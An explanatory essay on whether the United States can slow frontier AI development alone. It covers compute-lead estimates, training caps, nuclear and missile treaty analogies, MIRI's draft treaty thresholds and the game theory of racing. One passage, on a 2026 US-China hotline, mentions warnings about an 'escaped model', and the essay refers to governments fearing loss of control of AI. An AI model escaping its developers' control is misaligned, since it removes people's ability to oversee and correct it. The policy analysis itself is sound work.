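Musk told Sunak in 2023 that safety controls would be pointless if China took no part. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that America has enough of a lead to slow down even on its own. Parrack puts the American lead in AI compute at about nine to one, higher than the five to one implied by Epoch AI's figures from May 2025. America's lead in research is a few months and is more fragile, because a rival can copy a model or steal its weights.

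Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

These figures allow a rough check on Dean and Larsen's cap. If both developers now devote 66 percent of their compute to capabilities and only the American one drops to 20 percent, its research compute falls from 3.5 times the Chinese developer's to 3.5 × 20 ÷ 66, or about 1.06 times, which removes almost the entire advantage. Under the stricter 15 percent cap, which Dean and Larsen expect to gain a year, the ratio falls to 0.8, so the Chinese developer has more. America would still have far more chips for serving users and for defence, and could raise the cap if China caught up.

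Parrack's essay acknowledges that its argument would be weaker if China pooled the compute of several companies or if export controls failed. But racing also has drawbacks. Failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them.

Lifland and colleagues argued in August that American limits would slow China as well. Chinese developers train some models on the output of American ones, and if America limited training, they would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The effect would be strongest while China was behind and would end once its developers no longer needed to copy.

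### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Altman and others have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare their material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, cameras and seals. The agency can't punish violations itself, but it can report them to the United Nations Security Council, whose members decide what to do.

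Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways. Few factories can make them, large projects need a lot of them, and inspectors can count them. But a country can use the same chips for medicine, advertising or a dangerous training run, and can copy a finished model at almost no cost.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. An AI treaty with the same exemption would not require inspections in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

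Anthropic's comparison with missile treaties fits better here. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and stationed inspectors outside one of each other's missile factories for 13 years, even though they didn't trust each other. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it, so inspections can reveal a violation without preventing it.

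*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Only countries with a certificate could import advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join. This incentive could work well for countries that have to buy their chips abroad. China also makes its own, though far fewer than Nvidia, so the incentive would weaken for China as its chip industry grew.

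### The treaty drafted at MIRI

The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI, the nonprofit that wants an international halt. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues there published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The main limits are:

- Training above 10^24 FLOP is forbidden.
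- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is allowed under monitoring.
- Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.
- Research that would bring superintelligence closer, or make the treaty harder to verify, is forbidden.

People could keep using existing AI systems under the treaty, but it would severely limit new training. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 38 times as much compute as the treaty would allow.

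The cluster limit makes sense given the training limit. Sixteen H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second and would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the cluster limit wouldn't catch every small run that the treaty is meant to monitor.

Verification would combine chip tracking, inspections, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. The research ban would be the hardest part to verify, because a few people can do research without a data centre. Barnett co-wrote the treaty, and his measurements of how much innovation is possible with little compute help to explain why it restricts research as well as training. The research ban would intrude much further on scientific freedom than any limit on chips.

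Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that better algorithms could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Washington and Beijing have agreed to far less. In September 2026, during a state visit hosted by President Trump, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A warning about an escaped model could prevent a misunderstanding, but the hotline doesn't limit training in either country.

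### Would American limits make an agreement more likely?

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers should resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei wants to regulate American companies instead of pausing, and to seek coordination with China while continuing to block its access to advanced chips.

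josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work. The reasoning is easiest to see if each government's greatest fear is falling behind. Each would then most like to race while the other slows, and least like to slow while the other races. Racing is the better choice whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer to slow down together. A country that slowed first would also have given up something it could have traded for a promise.

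A government that mainly fears losing control of AI gains little by building a dangerous system first, so it may be willing to slow down if it can check that others are doing the same. An American limit would then be useful evidence of American restraint, particularly if Chinese inspectors could verify it. Export controls complicate this, since a government denied chips may see any offer to slow down together as an attempt to keep it behind.

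In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a middle course for companies, in which a developer would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. Critics would rather the developer promise to stop only if others do. Irving replies that such a promise isn't necessarily easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. A country could similarly adopt a cap on training that expired after a year unless China adopted one too. It would risk losing a year of its lead, and officials would have to decide before the year ended whether China's cap was real.
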